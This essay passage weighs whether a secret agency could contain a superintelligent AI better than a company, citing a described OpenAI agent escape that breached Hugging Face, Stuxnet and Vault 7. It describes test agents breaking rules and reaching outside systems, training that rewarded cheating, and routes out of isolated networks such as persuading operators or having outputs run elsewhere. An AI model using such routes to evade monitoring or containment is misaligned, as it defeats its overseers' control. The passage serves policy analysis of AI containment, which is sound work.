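OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity. That seems to be true, but by then the victim had already detected, stopped and announced the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI had missed or not acted on.

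An escape can expose a hidden project before its owners know anything has happened, so an agency might first learn of its system's behaviour from the news. Within a week of Hugging Face's announcement, the public knew that OpenAI had an unreleased model more capable than its best product.

A secret government programme has lost control of its software before. Stuxnet, which reporters and former officials attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. It then spread to computers far outside the plant, and in 2010 a small security company in Belarus found a copy. Stuxnet had no intelligence of its own and spread because its instructions worked too well, but its discovery still exposed one of the most closely guarded operations of its time.

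Unlike OpenAI, the NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its job, so a foreign victim who traced its system's attack to Fort Meade would probably assume that a person had ordered it. That would keep the system secret but risk a serious quarrel with a government that thought the attack was deliberate. The agency would also find it hard to call the victim and help with the clean-up, as OpenAI did.

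### Would an isolated network hold it?

The agents in OpenAI's test had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internet-connected service that fetched software for them. A classified network with no outside connection would have blocked that route, and this is probably the best argument that an agency could contain such a system better than a company.

Natanz was also isolated, and Stuxnet got in anyway, almost certainly because a person carried it. People would still have to bring software updates and new intelligence to an isolated superintelligence and take out its answers, since it would be useless if nobody could consult it. If an answer included a computer program and the agency ran it on another network, the system would have affected something outside its own network. A very capable system might also persuade an operator to help it. Tighter isolation makes the system safer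 but less useful, and officials who had spent billions on it would be under pressure to loosen the rules.

OpenAI's investigators put much of the blame on the model's training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making a system do what its makers intend) as of security. An agency could copy a company's security measures fairly easily. But if it started from a company's model, it would also inherit any bad behavior the model had learned, perhaps without the training records that would help explain it.

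None of this evidence comes from a superintelligent system, because nobody is known to have built one. The thefts are still a good guide, since a model's file can be stolen in the same way however capable the model is. The Hugging Face incident is a much weaker guide, because those agents got in one another's way, misunderstood how their test worked and left a trail that investigators could follow. A superintelligence might make none of these mistakes, and monitoring that caught the agents late would then miss it entirely. It might also be better at understanding what its operators wanted, and not try to leave. The evidence doesn't show which is more likely, but an agency shouldn't assume that the system would not try to leave.

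### Does secrecy make containment easier?

Secrecy makes theft harder. A foreign intelligence service can't steal from a project it doesn't know about, and one that only suspects the project exists must first find the building and the people. A secret project would also have no customers sending the model millions of requests and no public product for outsiders to probe for weaknesses, and it would have fewer copies of the weights. Its managers could test a model for an extra year without losing a market to competitors, though they might still worry about falling behind China.

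Secrecy mostly makes accidents harder to prevent. In 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the Manhattan Project's plant at Oak Ridge and found workers storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. They didn't know this was possible, because the army hadn't told them what the material was for. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to fix the problem. He recalled that the army let him explain the danger only after he warned that Los Alamos could not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

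OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem. One team had seen the agents breaking the rules in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about it, even though everyone worked at the same company and was free to talk. In an agency that compartmentalizes information, those leaders might not have been allowed to know.

A secret project would also lose outside reviewers. After the incident, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour and published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), although the warning signs went back to May. An agency could hire reviewers with security clearances and give them wider access. But few people can do this work, fewer still have clearances, and they would report to the officials whose project they were judging. If an accident were kept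 secret, the rest of the field would learn nothing from it and might repeat it.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew the lesson that "AI safety won’t be solved by any single company working in secret". He has a commercial interest in openness, and openness has risks too, since anyone can get published weights without stealing them. OpenAI also wasn't a secret organisation, so secrecy can't have caused its failure, though companies hide embarrassing facts just as agencies do.

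Somebody outside usually finds out about an agency's security failures. An extract from the CIA's secret report on Vault 7 became public after it was used as evidence in a court case. Senator Wyden's office, in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, describes how he obtained the extract and used it to ask what the agencies had fixed. That was in 2020, three years after the investigators had finished and four after the theft. Officials who reported a near miss in a secret superintelligence project would risk the project, their careers and perhaps an attack by a rival. If they kept quiet, they could be fairly sure that no victim outside would ever learn of it. Many would report it anyway, but some of Teixeira's colleagues said nothing even though they had far less to lose.

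An agency could probably protect the weights better than today's companies do if it applied its strictest rules from the first day and kept to them, which the CIA's hacking unit did not do. It would probably be worse than the companies at noticing that the system itself was going wrong. That trade-off would be worthwhile for a document or a spy plane, but a superintelligence can cause harm without being stolen.
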